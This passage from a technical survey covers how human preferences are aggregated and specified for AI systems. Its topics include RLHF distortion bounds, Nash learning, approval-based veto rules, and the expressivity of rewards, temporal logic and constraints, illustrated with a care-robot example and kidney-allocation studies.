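With more than two options, the pooled fit behaves like the Borda count, the voting rule from the previous section. An option's Borda score is its average chance of beating another option drawn from those being compared. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each option, the Bradley-Terry scores rank the options in the same order as their Borda scores. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate must equal its observed one, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so the option with the highest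 observed win rate gets the highest score.

Suppose 55 people rank the robot's policies C, B, A, another 45 rank them B, A, C, and nobody makes a mistake. C beats each of the others by 55 to 45, so its Borda score is 55 per cent. B gets 45 per cent against C and 100 per cent against A, so it wins with a score of 72.5 per cent. B may well be a good compromise, but C would have won if the designers had left out A, which nobody ranks first. This effect is a particular problem for chatbot answers because the same answer often appears in several wordings. Halpern and colleagues describe how these near-duplicates can change the scores of other answers, so the result depends partly on which answers the chatbot happened to generate.

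Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already identified the underlying problem, which they called hidden context. This is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The pooled model trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms those who need the money. They prove that no deterministic algorithm given only comparisons can always recover the order of the average utilities, even with unlimited data. They also point out that the Borda count gives raters a reason to lie, for example by ranking a favourite's closest rival last.

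The hidden context can also be the question the raters were answering. In a dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful answer 3.7 per cent of the time, and one trained on both halves preferred it 25.1 per cent of the time. They then trained a model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. Judging answers by the bottom of that range cut the figure to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The range records that raters disagreed, which a single score cannot do, but not who disagreed or why.

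A different fitting method does not solve the problem in general either. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that, under certain assumptions about the data, the standard fit averages people's utilities with less weight on those whose choices vary least, so someone who feels ten times as strongly has less than ten times the influence. Their alternative maximises the number of choices the model predicts correctly. In tests with simulated people, it reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. They prove that it ranks the options correctly if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The utilities of the hundred people in the robot example are not, and at a temperature of 50 this method would also choose C, because on a single pair it follows the majority of choices.

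### How much average utility can be lost

The previous section used distortion to measure the loss across a chatbot's many queries, but it can also measure the loss across people. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility obtained, so a perfect choice has a distortion of 1. Suppose the sixty give A a utility of 0 and C 0.1, while the forty give A 0.9 and C 0. The averages are 0.36 for A and 0.06 for C, so choosing C has a distortion of 6. If the sixty instead gave A 0.9 and C 1, the averages would be 0.90 and 0.60, and choosing C would have a distortion of only 1.5. Each person's utility gaps are the same in both cases, so the comparisons would be the same too. Distortion depends on where each person's zero lies, which can't be inferred from the comparisons.

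Gölz and colleagues define the distortion of a training method as the worst case over all populations, given unlimited comparisons. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. Unless β is small, this is close to half the temperature.

The proof constructs a population whose comparisons contain no useful information. At a temperature of 50, suppose about 20 per cent of people give one special option a utility of 1 and every other option 0, while the rest give the special option 0 and every other option 0.01. When people compare the special option with any other, the minority always picks it and the majority picks it about 38 per cent of the time, so it is chosen 50 per cent of the time overall. Comparisons between two ordinary options are also even, because everyone values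 them equally. A method can therefore only guess which option is special, however many people it samples. Yet that option's average utility is about 0.197, against 0.008 for each of the others, a ratio of roughly 24.

Collecting several comparisons from each person could help, because a method could use a person's choices to infer which group they belong to. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of people in a population, under certain assumptions about the form of their utilities. But Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound still applies to any method that gives no more than an equal share of probability to an option that loses to every other option head to head. The standard methods meet this condition.

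| Method | Worst-case distortion, free to choose any policy | Worst-case distortion, kept close to a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β for large β, at most on the order of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

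The second column of bounds matters because developers normally keep a chatbot close to the reference model, the one they started from, so that it does not drift into strange behaviour. One of the proofs shows how this can go badly wrong, using three answers to a prompt. Most people love the first, but the reference model almost never produces it, so a chatbot that must stay close to that model has to choose, in practice, between the other two. The majority gets a little utility (1/β) from the second answer and none from the third, which a tiny minority loves. Nearly all the comparisons set the second or third answer against the first, and both nearly always lose.

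With a temperature of 10, a member of the majority picks the second answer over the first about 12 times in 100,000, and the third over the first about 5 times in 100,000. If one person in 5,000 loves the third answer, the order of the overall win rates reverses. RLHF then trains the chatbot to give the third answer, whose average utility is 0.0002, instead of the second, whose average utility is 0.1. The example relies on an extreme mismatch between the answers people compare and those the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match.

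Instead of using scores, Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers people would prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any rival policy that is equally free to depart from the reference model. The corresponding rule in voting theory, maximal lotteries, chooses a probability distribution over the options, called a lottery, that no other lottery beats on average. If one option beats all the others head to head, it gets all the probability. If the majorities form a cycle, the rule divides the probability among the options in it.

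The proof that Nash learning reaches the optimum starts from the fact that its policy wins at least half its comparisons against any permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. A given amount of utility raises a policy's win rate most when it is spread over many slight preferences, and least when it is concentrated in a few of the strongest possible ones. The ratio between these two effects is the same expression as in the lower bound, about β/2, so a policy that wins half its comparisons against the best one can be worse by at most that factor. The Borda winner only has to do well against an average opponent, so its proof applies the ratio twice and yields its square.

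These guarantees only limit how bad the worst case can be, so Nash learning can still make the wrong choice. With only A and C on offer at a temperature of 50, it would choose C, because C wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The resulting distortion of 6 is well within the guaranteed limit of 25. Gölz and colleagues note that if people would pick the worst possible option over the best only once in a hundred times, the temperature is about 4.6 and Nash learning's distortion is guaranteed to be no more than 2.34. They also stress that high average utility is only a minimal requirement, since a chatbot can achieve it and still treat some people badly.

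### Where acceptable ends

Instead of a single objective, the designers may want a list of policies the robot must never follow. Rankings cannot supply that list, because a ranking doesn't mark the point below which options are unacceptable. Suppose two users both rank B over C over A, but one would accept any of the three and the other would return the robot unless it followed B. Any scores fitted to their rankings would be identical. Even their exact utilities would not identify the unacceptable policies unless each user also said where her limit was.

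One approach is to ask people about their limits directly. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) models stakeholders who each have a private minimum standard and can only accept or reject proposals. A proposal may be a lottery over the options, which a stakeholder accepts if its expected utility for her reaches her minimum. In one example with three options and three stakeholders, each option is unacceptable to somebody, but everyone accepts a lottery that gives the options probabilities of 25, 60 and 15 per cent. In another, two people each insist on a different option at least 60 per cent of the time, so no lottery can satisfy both. The algorithm either finds a lottery that everyone accepts or establishes that none exists. The number of questions has to grow at least in proportion to the number of people.

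A lottery suits a company that sends some of its traffic to a cautious model and the rest to a more capable one, but it suits the robot's user less well. If she means that nobody may ever call without her consent, a lottery that follows policy A 15 per cent of the time breaks her rule whenever A is chosen, even if its average result is good. In the model, her minimum standard is a limit on expected utility rather than on what the robot may do.

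Unanimity is also a demanding requirement for a large group. Dong and colleagues, whose work ARIA funded, look for less demanding rules. They ask each person to assign a utility to every option and to say which options she approves, which must be all those at or above her own utility threshold. Their rules return the options that have society's consent, which may be all, some or none of them. They consider three reasons for excluding an option: too few people approve of it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a decisively better option is available.

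The first reason leads to an approval threshold, such as half the voters. Dong and colleagues prove that only threshold rules judge each option independently of the others, treat voters alike, treat options alike when everyone values them equally, and never drop an option because it gained an approval. But the result of a threshold rule depends only on the number of objections, so it is the same whether a quarter of the population object mildly and for unrelated reasons or a united quarter consider the option the worst of all.

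Their Disapproval Veto Core protects the united quarter. It adapts a voting rule that the economist Hervé Moulin devised in 1981 for rankings alone. A group can block an option if nobody in the group approves of it and the share of all options that every member prefers to it is greater than one minus the group's share of the voters. A larger group therefore needs fewer options that all its members prefer.

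Suppose the panel of twelve that voted on the robot now considers five policies: A, B, C, D (ring her daughter at once) and E (switch on a camera and let a remote operator decide). Nine members approve of E. The other three disapprove of it and rank it last. With 75 per cent approval, E passes a majority threshold. But the three dissenters are a quarter of the panel, so they can block E if they all prefer more than 75 per cent of the options to it. They prefer four of the five, or 80 per cent, so E is excluded. If one of them had ranked E last but still approved of it, the other two would have had to prefer more than 83 per cent of the options to E, and E would have passed because they preferred only 80 per cent.

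Usefully, the rule can be used to identify the group responsible for each exclusion, so the result records the three dissenters, though not their reasons. But their power depends on the list of options. If the designers had offered only A, C and E, the dissenters could have preferred at most two of the three options (67 per cent) to E, and E would have passed. Whoever draws up the list therefore helps decide which minorities can block anything, and the method takes the list as given.

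The Disapproval Veto Core can also retain an option that nobody approves of. Suppose four people rank five options. Each ranks a different one of the first four last, and all of them rank the fifth second to last. Each person approves only of her top three, so the first four options have three approvals each and the fifth has none. Each person can block her last choice, because she prefers 80 per cent of the options to it and blocking it alone requires more than 75 per cent. No group can block the fifth, because the larger the group, the fewer options all its members prefer to it. The fifth is therefore the only option left. Moulin's original rule gives the same result, and it cannot detect the problem because it uses only rankings.

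The Approval-Weighted Veto Core fixes this by dividing the size of the group by the number of people who approve of the option, instead of by the number of voters. It also excludes any option with no approvals. This leaves the four people in the example with no acceptable option, a result that may be unwelcome but is accurate by the standard of proportional vetoes. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a society content with weaker protection for minorities could reasonably accept the first four.

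The weighted version compares the three dissenters on the robot panel with the nine approvers instead of all twelve members, which raises their weight from a quarter to a third. A small minority therefore gains only a little power, while a disapproving majority gains much more. Suppose seven of the twelve disapprove of a policy that each of them ranks third of five. Under the original version, they need to agree that 42 per cent of the options are better, but each of them ranks only 40 per cent higher. Under the weighted version, seven against five is more than enough, whether or not they agree on anything better. The change also prevents an option from gaining society's consent because more people who disapproved of it joined the vote, which could happen under the original version.

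To account for the third reason, Dong and colleagues compare options head to head, counting any option a person approves as better for her than any she does not. If some options have everyone's approval, the resulting rule keeps only those. Applying this rule after the Approval-Weighted Veto Core accounts for all three reasons.

They tested the rules on five datasets: 319 sets of AI answers to ethical prompts, 600 simulated elections, nine surveys from real elections, 60 sets of hypothetical kidney recipients, and 60 sets of policies for self-driving cars. The majority threshold accepted an option that a minority could have blocked in 50 of the 319 sets of AI answers and 37 of the 60 kidney cases, but never in the election surveys or the driving cases. The Disapproval Veto Core accepted an option that less than half the voters approved of in 52 sets of AI answers and in all the election,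 kidney and driving cases. In the typical election survey, only 4 per cent of voters approved of the least popular option it accepted. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core never accepted either kind of option, as the proofs guarantee, and it accepted about as many options as the majority threshold did.

But only some of the approvals in these tests came from people. The kidney survey produced a set of weights for each participant, covering features of the recipients, and Dong and colleagues counted a recipient as approved if the weighted total was positive. For the driving policies, they generated the approvals from moral weights learned from people's choices in dilemmas. In both datasets, therefore, they added the line between acceptable and unacceptable themselves. Participants in the election surveys did state their approvals, but some scored a candidate they disapproved of higher than one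 they approved of, which the model rules out by assuming a single threshold per person. The people who ranked the AI answers could flag an answer as unacceptable but did not have to, so a missing flag might mean that the person accepted the answer or that they never considered the question.

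## What rewards, temporal logic and constraints can each express

Even if the care robot's designers know exactly how its user would rank every way it could behave, their specification may lose part of her ranking. The language they write it in may have no formula or reward function that produces that ranking, and asking her more questions would not change that.

### Comparing languages by the rankings they produce

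Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea exact. An environment consists of states, actions and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Every specification ranks the policies, with ties allowed, and the expressivity of a language is the set of rankings its specifications can produce. Language X is at least as expressive as language Y if, in every environment E,

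Ord_Y(E) ⊆ Ord_X(E)

where Ord_X(E) is the set of rankings of the policies in E that X can produce. Two languages may each produce a ranking that the other cannot, and then the choice between them determines which wishes can survive.

Subramani and colleagues compare whole rankings because training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a specification also has to rank the mediocre policies correctly. This is more demanding than making one particular policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that some reward function can always do that if the policy takes a fixed action in each state. That result rarely helps a designer, because anyone who could write the policy down would hardly need a reward function.

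Subramani and colleagues compare 17 specification languages and prove, for each of the 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express everything the second can. The standard language is the Markov reward, a reward function that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A reward machine adds memory in the form of a finite number of internal states. It moves between these states as events occur and switches reward functions as it moves. Linear temporal logic (LTL) ranks policies by the probability that their behaviour satisfies a formula. Reward machines can produce every policy ranking that Markov rewards can, and more. But reward machines and LTL can each produce rankings that the other cannot. The same is true when either is compared with several less common languages, such as one that scores policies only by their long-run average reward.

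One of the proofs uses an environment with two states. In the care robot's version, the robot starts in a state where it has never called anyone without consent. Each day it makes such a call with probability α, and after the first one it can never return to the starting state. Suppose the user cares only about whether the robot ever makes such a call. She ranks α = 0 above every other value and is indifferent among the rest. The LTL formula "never call without consent" produces this ranking. If α is 0, the robot satisfies the formula with probability 1. If α is above 0, that probability is 0, because the formula covers infinitely many days and the robot is certain to make such a call eventually.

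No Markov reward can produce this ranking. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each day it begins in the starting state, with a discount factor of 0.99. Its expected total is 100 if α is 0, about 99 if α is one in ten thousand, about 50 if α is one in a hundred, and 1 if it makes the call on the first day. Other reward functions give other totals, but because discounting makes distant rewards add almost nothing, a tiny change in α always changes the total only slightly. If every α above 0 has the same total, α = 0 must have that total too. Reward machines can't produce the ranking either, for the same reason.

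The formula is better only if the user has this preference. A robot with an α of one in ten thousand will make its first call without consent after about 27 years on average, yet LTL gives it the same rank as a robot that makes one on the first day. If she would much rather have the first robot, the formula omits that preference. Adding a time limit recovers part of it, since the first robot has a 96 per cent chance of getting through a year without such a call.

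A single LTL formula cannot always express a ranking of three options. Suppose the user is on the floor and says nothing, so that each of the three original policies leads to one definite course of events. Policy A calls at once, B calls after four minutes, and C waits. She ranks B over C over A. An LTL formula is either true or false of each course of events, so it can separate B from the other two, or A from the other two, but it cannot put all three in order. A Markov reward could give B, C and A the values 1, 0 and −1 in an environment with a single state and three actions, which is the case Subramani and colleagues use. The designers could also write two formulas and say which matters more, but neither formula would contain that priority.

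Engineers often write a goal in LTL and then convert it into a reward so that a learning algorithm can pursue it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes the usual steps. Software turns the formula into an automaton that tracks progress towards satisfying it, combines the automaton with the model of the environment, and constructs a reward for the combination. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because these methods aim only to find a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. But Shao notes that earlier methods guaranteed to find such a policy rely on key parameters for that guarantee, and it is unclear how to choose them. These parameters are added technical content that the user could not be expected to check.

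### What a step-by-step reward leaves out

Suppose the robot checks on its user every morning and every evening, either by voice or by camera. She wants one of each every day, in either order. A Markov reward can't produce this ranking. To rank voice-then-camera above voice-then-voice, it would have to reward the camera more than the voice in the evening, but to rank camera-then-voice above camera-then-camera, it would have to reward the voice more than the camera in the evening. Subramani and colleagues adapted this proof from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). A reward machine can produce the ranking by recording the morning's check, and LTL can produce it by requiring every voice check to be followed by a camera check and every camera check by a voice check. An ordinary reward would also be enough if the designers added the morning's check to the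 state description, but they would have to know that it mattered before they fixed the list of states.

A reward can also add preferences that nobody expressed. Suppose the user now accepts any combination except two camera checks. If the three acceptable combinations must tie, a voice check has to earn the same as a camera check in the morning, and likewise in the evening, so two camera checks tie with them too. A designer can avoid this by giving 1 for every voice check and 0 for every camera check. Two camera checks then rank last, as she wanted, but two voice checks rank first, a preference she never expressed.

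Abel and colleagues consider three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of courses of events. For each, they prove that there are some tasks no Markov reward can express. They also give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists. They tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and such failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. People don't choose their values at random, so the test doesn't estimate how often a reward would fail to express what people actually want, but it does show that failures are not confined to contrived cases.

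Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that suits them all. A designer who ships the same reward function to every home may therefore fail, even if he could have written a correct one for each.

Skalse and Abate identify three broader kinds of wish that Markov rewards usually cannot express. The one most relevant to the previous section is the wish to pursue several objectives at once. Suppose two residents share the robot, and each has their own reward function. A single reward can reproduce a ranking based on both only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the two. Skalse and Abate compare this result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about adding up people's utilities. If the residents agree that the robot should maximise whichever of their total rewards is lower, no single reward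 can express this, unless the same resident has the lower total under every policy. The best next action may depend on whom the robot has already helped, which a Markov reward cannot take into account. Putting a panel's wishes into one reward function therefore means choosing a weighted sum, even if the panel considered a different rule fairer.

Reward functions can also fail to capture attitudes to risk. Someone may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second averages 5.5. Economists usually model this by applying a curve to the total, such as a logarithm, so that each extra point counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that if two reward functions rank all possible courses of events in the same order, their totals can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or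 more. A reward function therefore cannot reproduce another's totals with such a curve applied. Designers can sometimes work around this in particular environments, but they need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not produce the same behaviour elsewhere.

The third kind of wish concerns what could happen. The user may want to be able to cancel a call at any moment, even if she never does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. In any one home, the designers could list every state in which she can reach the cancel button and reward the robot for staying in those states. But no ordinary reward expresses a genuinely modal task in all environments, so they would need a new list for every home and every rearrangement of the furniture. LTL does not help, because its formulas describe only what does happen. A related language, computation tree logic, can express many statements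 about what is possible.

Using several rewards removes some of these limits. Miura shows in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of rewards picks out that set when each reward has a minimum total that a policy must reach. For the morning and evening checks, one reward could count voice checks and another camera checks, each with a minimum. These minimums separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones but don't rank the acceptable ones.

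### When a reward is enough

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) establishes what a person's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. The preferences are over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. They must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) and a fifth condition.

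The extra condition is called temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the user prefers future x to future y, and we put the same step t in front of both. Her preference for "t, then x" over "t, then y" must be γ(t) times as strong as her preference for x over y. The factor γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on t, and we can compare the strengths using lotteries. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if a Markov reward represents them, with γ(t) as the discount factor. The discount can therefore vary from step to step, while Subramani and colleagues keep it constant. If preferences meet only the first four conditions, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history, which a robot with limited memory might be unable to store.

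The theorem helps identify which condition a user's preferences violate. The user who wants one voice check and one camera check violates the fifth condition. The morning's check reverses which check she prefers in the evening, and multiplying a preference by a number between 0 and 1 cannot reverse it. Someone who would not accept even the smallest risk of an unwanted call for any benefit violates continuity.

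Whether these failures matter depends on whether the conditions are requirements of rationality or convenient assumptions. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that readers who accept von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions may wonder how much the more expressive languages add. Wanting one check of each kind is reasonable, and the designers can accommodate it by changing the description of the state. An absolute refusal to run any risk is harder to defend, because under such a rule a robot that can mishear its user could never phone anyone for her. Most people who say "never" probably don't mean that.

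### A constraint written as a penalty

The simplest way to put policy C, "never call without her consent", into a reward function is to subtract a penalty λ for each violation. Suppose the designers score usefulness in points. The user has bruised her wrist and doesn't want a doctor, but calling one would gain 10 points. The robot will respect her refusal only if λ is greater than 10. On another day, she seems to ask the robot to ring a friend. The call is worth 5 points, but there is a 1 per cent risk that the robot misheard and the call is a violation. She wants it to take that risk. The expected score is 5 − 0.01λ, which is positive only if λ is less than 500.

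Any penalty between 10 and 500 therefore gives the behaviour she wants in both cases, and nothing she or anyone else said determines which to use. The choice matters in new cases. Suppose the line is bad and the risk of mishearing rises to 10 per cent. With a penalty of 20, ringing the friend has an expected score of 3, so the robot rings. With a penalty of 400, the expected score is −35, so it doesn't. By choosing the penalty, the designers set the rate at which the robot trades usefulness against consent, probably without asking her.

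Now suppose she breaks her hip and insists that her refusal of help still stands. The designers value a call at 600 points, so the penalty must be above 600 to protect her refusal, but it must be below 500 to let the robot ring her friend. No penalty meets both conditions, although her wishes are easy to state and to follow.

The designers could use two penalties, perhaps 700 for overriding a refusal the robot has understood and 100 for calling because it misheard her. That may be what she means, since many people resent being overruled more than being misunderstood. But "never call without her consent" doesn't contain this distinction, so somebody would have to ask her about it. The robot would also need a state that records what it heard.

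### Limits on probability and strict priorities

A chance constraint leaves violations out of the score. The robot maximises usefulness while keeping the probability of a violation below a limit, such as 2 per cent for each decision. It may ring the friend, because the risk of a violation is 1 per cent, but it may not override a refusal, whether that would gain 10 points or 600.

A lexicographic order puts the objectives in strict priority, like the letters of words in a dictionary. The robot first makes the probability of a violation as low as possible, and usefulness only breaks ties. It would never override her, but it would never ring her friend either, because not ringing carries no risk at all. (The designers could also leave some priorities open, as the rulebooks in the next section do.)

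| Case | What she wants | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 700 | 2% limit per decision | Lexicographic order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override refusal, gain 10 | No call | No call | No call | No call | No call |
| Ring friend, gain 5, risk 1% | Call | Call | No call | Call | No call |
| Override refusal, gain 600 | No call | Call | No call | No call | No call |

Only the chance constraint gets all three cases right, and only if the robot is not allowed to choose at random. If random choices are allowed, the robot can override her refusal 2 per cent of the time and stay within the limit. In the broken-hip case, this raises the expected score by 0.02 × 600 = 12 points, so an optimiser would do it. The designers can forbid random choices, but only if they notice the problem.

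They also have to decide what period the limit covers. If the robot rings the friend every day, each time with a 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one violation in a year is about 97 per cent. A limit of 2 per cent for the whole year would allow only two such calls. "Never without my consent" doesn't indicate which limit to use.

Subramani and colleagues show why a reward cannot reproduce a chance constraint. Suppose a robot must reach a good outcome with probability at least one half, and any higher probability is no better. Always reaching the outcome is then better than never reaching it, but only as good as reaching it half the time. If the good outcome has value a and the bad one value b, the first requirement gives a > b, and the second gives a = ½a + ½b, so a = b, which contradicts the first. This rules out Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL, and any other method that gives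 each course of events a number and takes the average. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for constraints on an expected total. A single reward can replace such a constraint only in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit or none can exceed it.

Subramani and colleagues prove that in some environments no scoring system can reproduce a lexicographic order, even if each policy can be given any number as its score. Each possible probability of a violation would need its own stretch of the number line, within which policies are ordered by usefulness. Because these stretches can't overlap, each would contain a fraction that no other stretch does, but there are more probabilities between 0 and 1 than there are fractions. With a finite list of policies, a large enough penalty for violations can reproduce the order, but it would also stop the robot from ringing the friend.

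The most expressive language in the comparison is a direct ranking of all policies, which nobody could write down for a real robot. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive languages are practical to optimise in general, but they do not measure how expressivity trades off against practicality. Most of their results concern policies without memory. Most methods that learn from people's choices, including the reward models behind chatbots, fit an ordinary reward. Skalse and Abate point out that these methods rest on a wrong assumption when no such reward can express the person's preferences.

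### Degrees of satisfaction

A penalty turns a firm limit into a matter of degree, whereas temporal logic in its ordinary form does not capture how badly a limit is missed. If a formula requires the robot to call within four minutes, a call one second late violates it just as much as a call an hour late.

Engineers who use STL often measure the degree to which a formula is satisfied or violated with a robustness score, which is how far the signals would have to change before the formula switched between true and false. For the requirement "stay at least 0.1 metres from any obstacle", a robot that comes no closer than 0.3 metres scores 0.2, and one that comes within 0.04 metres scores −0.06. When a formula joins two requirements with "and", the score is the lower of the two.

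That rule compares quantities in different units. Grover, Gupta and Křetínský (2026), in *Logic of Fuzzy Paths*, give the example of a robot that must stay at least 2,000 millimetres from a wall and keep the temperature at 18 degrees or more. If it comes 2 centimetres too close while the temperature is 10 degrees too low, the two scores are −20 and −10. The overall score is −20, and the temperature has no effect on it. If an engineer measures the distance in metres instead, the scores are −0.02 and −10, so the overall score is −10 and depends only on the temperature. The choice of unit sets a priority between the two requirements that nobody expressed. Rescaling can fix this, but somebody has to decide how many millimetres too close are as bad as one degree too cold.

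Even with a single quantity, the same deviation may be worse in one place than in another. Grover and colleagues note that in a narrow passage with a 50-centimetre margin, straying 10 centimetres from the ideal path may be fine, while straying 40 comes close to a collision. In a wide corridor, straying 40 centimetres may be normal. An engineer can capture this in STL by dividing space and time into many small boxes, each with its own limits, but the formula soon becomes hard to read.

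Their alternative makes whole paths the basic elements of the logic. A fuzzy path consists of an ideal position at each moment and a spread around it that shows how much deviation is acceptable. In one of their examples, the sideways spread shrinks steadily from 0.5 to 0.25 over three seconds, as it might when a robot enters a narrow gap. Operators combine the paths, so a specification can have the robot follow the middle of a corridor until it nears an obstacle, then pass on the left or right. Grover and colleagues want formulas that people find easier to write and understand, and that software can learn from demonstrations by computing the average position and spread at each moment. They do not aim for a more expressive language than STL. So far they have a prototype of the learning method.

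Learning the tolerances from demonstrations spares people from stating them as numbers, which they find difficult. But it treats frequent behaviour as preferred behaviour. People may keep to the middle of a hallway because there is a radiator along the wall, and may not mind a robot passing close to it. Averaging the demonstrations can also mislead. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs through it, so a person or an algorithm has to separate the two groups first.

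## Incomplete and unstable answers, and formal languages that can hold them

A utility function ranks every pair of options, and its ranking doesn't change over time. The care robot's user easily ranked her three policies, but another resident might have trouble. Suppose the designers ask him to choose between policy A (call for help at once) and policy C (never call without consent), and he says he can't. A is safer, but C leaves him in charge of his own life, and he doesn't know how to weigh one against the other.

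The designers could record a tie, u(A) = u(C). Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to test whether that would be right. Suppose the designers improve A slightly, for instance by having the robot unlock the front door so that paramedics needn't break it down. The resident prefers this version, A+, to A. If A and C were equally good for him, A+ would have to be better than C, because u(A+) > u(A) = u(C). If he still can't choose between A+ and C, he was not indifferent between A and C, and no utility function fits his answers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this a preferential gap, where a person neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good.

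The test isn't conclusive, because the unlocked door may be too small an improvement for him to take into account, or he may not have worked out his preference yet. Designers can try larger improvements and ask again another day, but they also need to know what people mean when they decline to choose.

### Flipping a coin

In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues tested the common assumption that people who won't choose are indifferent. Participants saw 15 pairs of hypothetical patients who needed the same kidney, described by age, drinking and number of young dependents. Sixty people had to pick a patient each time, and 62 others could answer "flip a coin" instead.

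Participants who had to choose gave 83 per cent of their votes to the more popular patient in each pair. Those who could flip a coin instead did so in 30 per cent of their answers. If they had flipped because they were indifferent, splitting those votes evenly between the two patients should have reproduced the 83 per cent, but the result is 77 per cent. Leaving those votes out gives 89 per cent. McElfresh and colleagues statistically rejected both ways of handling the coin flips, although their test counted every vote as independent when each person had cast 15. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 per cent of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient had a choice been required. Many of the participants who flipped a coin apparently leaned one way and did not want to act on it.

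In one of their cases, two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but when they could flip a coin instead, most did. A designer who saw only the forced choices would conclude that one drink a week should decide who gets a kidney, which most participants evidently didn't believe.

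A second experiment, with 132 people in each group, compared possible reasons for indecision. Each person judged 40 pairs of patients. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. Of the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, 29 best fitted a model in which people flip when the patients are too close in value, and 22 a model in which they flip when both patients seem deserving. A neural network, which doesn't specify a reason for flipping, did best for 30. Nobody's answers best fitted the model in which people flip unless one patient is better in every respect. This is evidence against the idea that indecision usually comes from conflicting values, though the model is a crude version of that idea and each fit used only 20 answers. For about a quarter of those who flipped, indecision looks more like a judgment that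 the patients differ too little to choose between them.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that light fine-tuning of language models on dilemmas about who should get a kidney brought their choices closer to people's and made them express indecision more often. However, the models still misjudged when indecision was appropriate.

### Changing answers

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs, six of which appeared twice, with the layout shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions gave a different answer to the same pair about 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. An earlier experiment with fewer than 50 participants had found a rate of 10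 to 18 per cent for controversial pairs. People changed their answers least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more often when the features were more divided.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for some inconsistency, but it assumes that the underlying scores stay fixed. Suppose one person picks A in every session one week and C in every session the next, while another wavers between them throughout. Each picks A half the time, so the model scores A and C equally for both people, and the scores don't distinguish a change of mind from indecision.

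To look for real change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The 147 participants who were steadier than average on both measures relied increasingly on the features they considered most important, while the 153 who were less steady on both kept changing the weights they gave to different features. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less steady group. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since no fixed rule can match two conflicting answers to the same question. But in three of four tests the errors also became more frequent over time, which purely random answers would not explain.

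A designer then has to decide which answers to use. People may rely on fewer features in later sessions because they are tired, in which case the early answers are better, or because they have worked out what matters to them, in which case the later ones are. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which is happening from choices alone, and they call for data on people's reasons.

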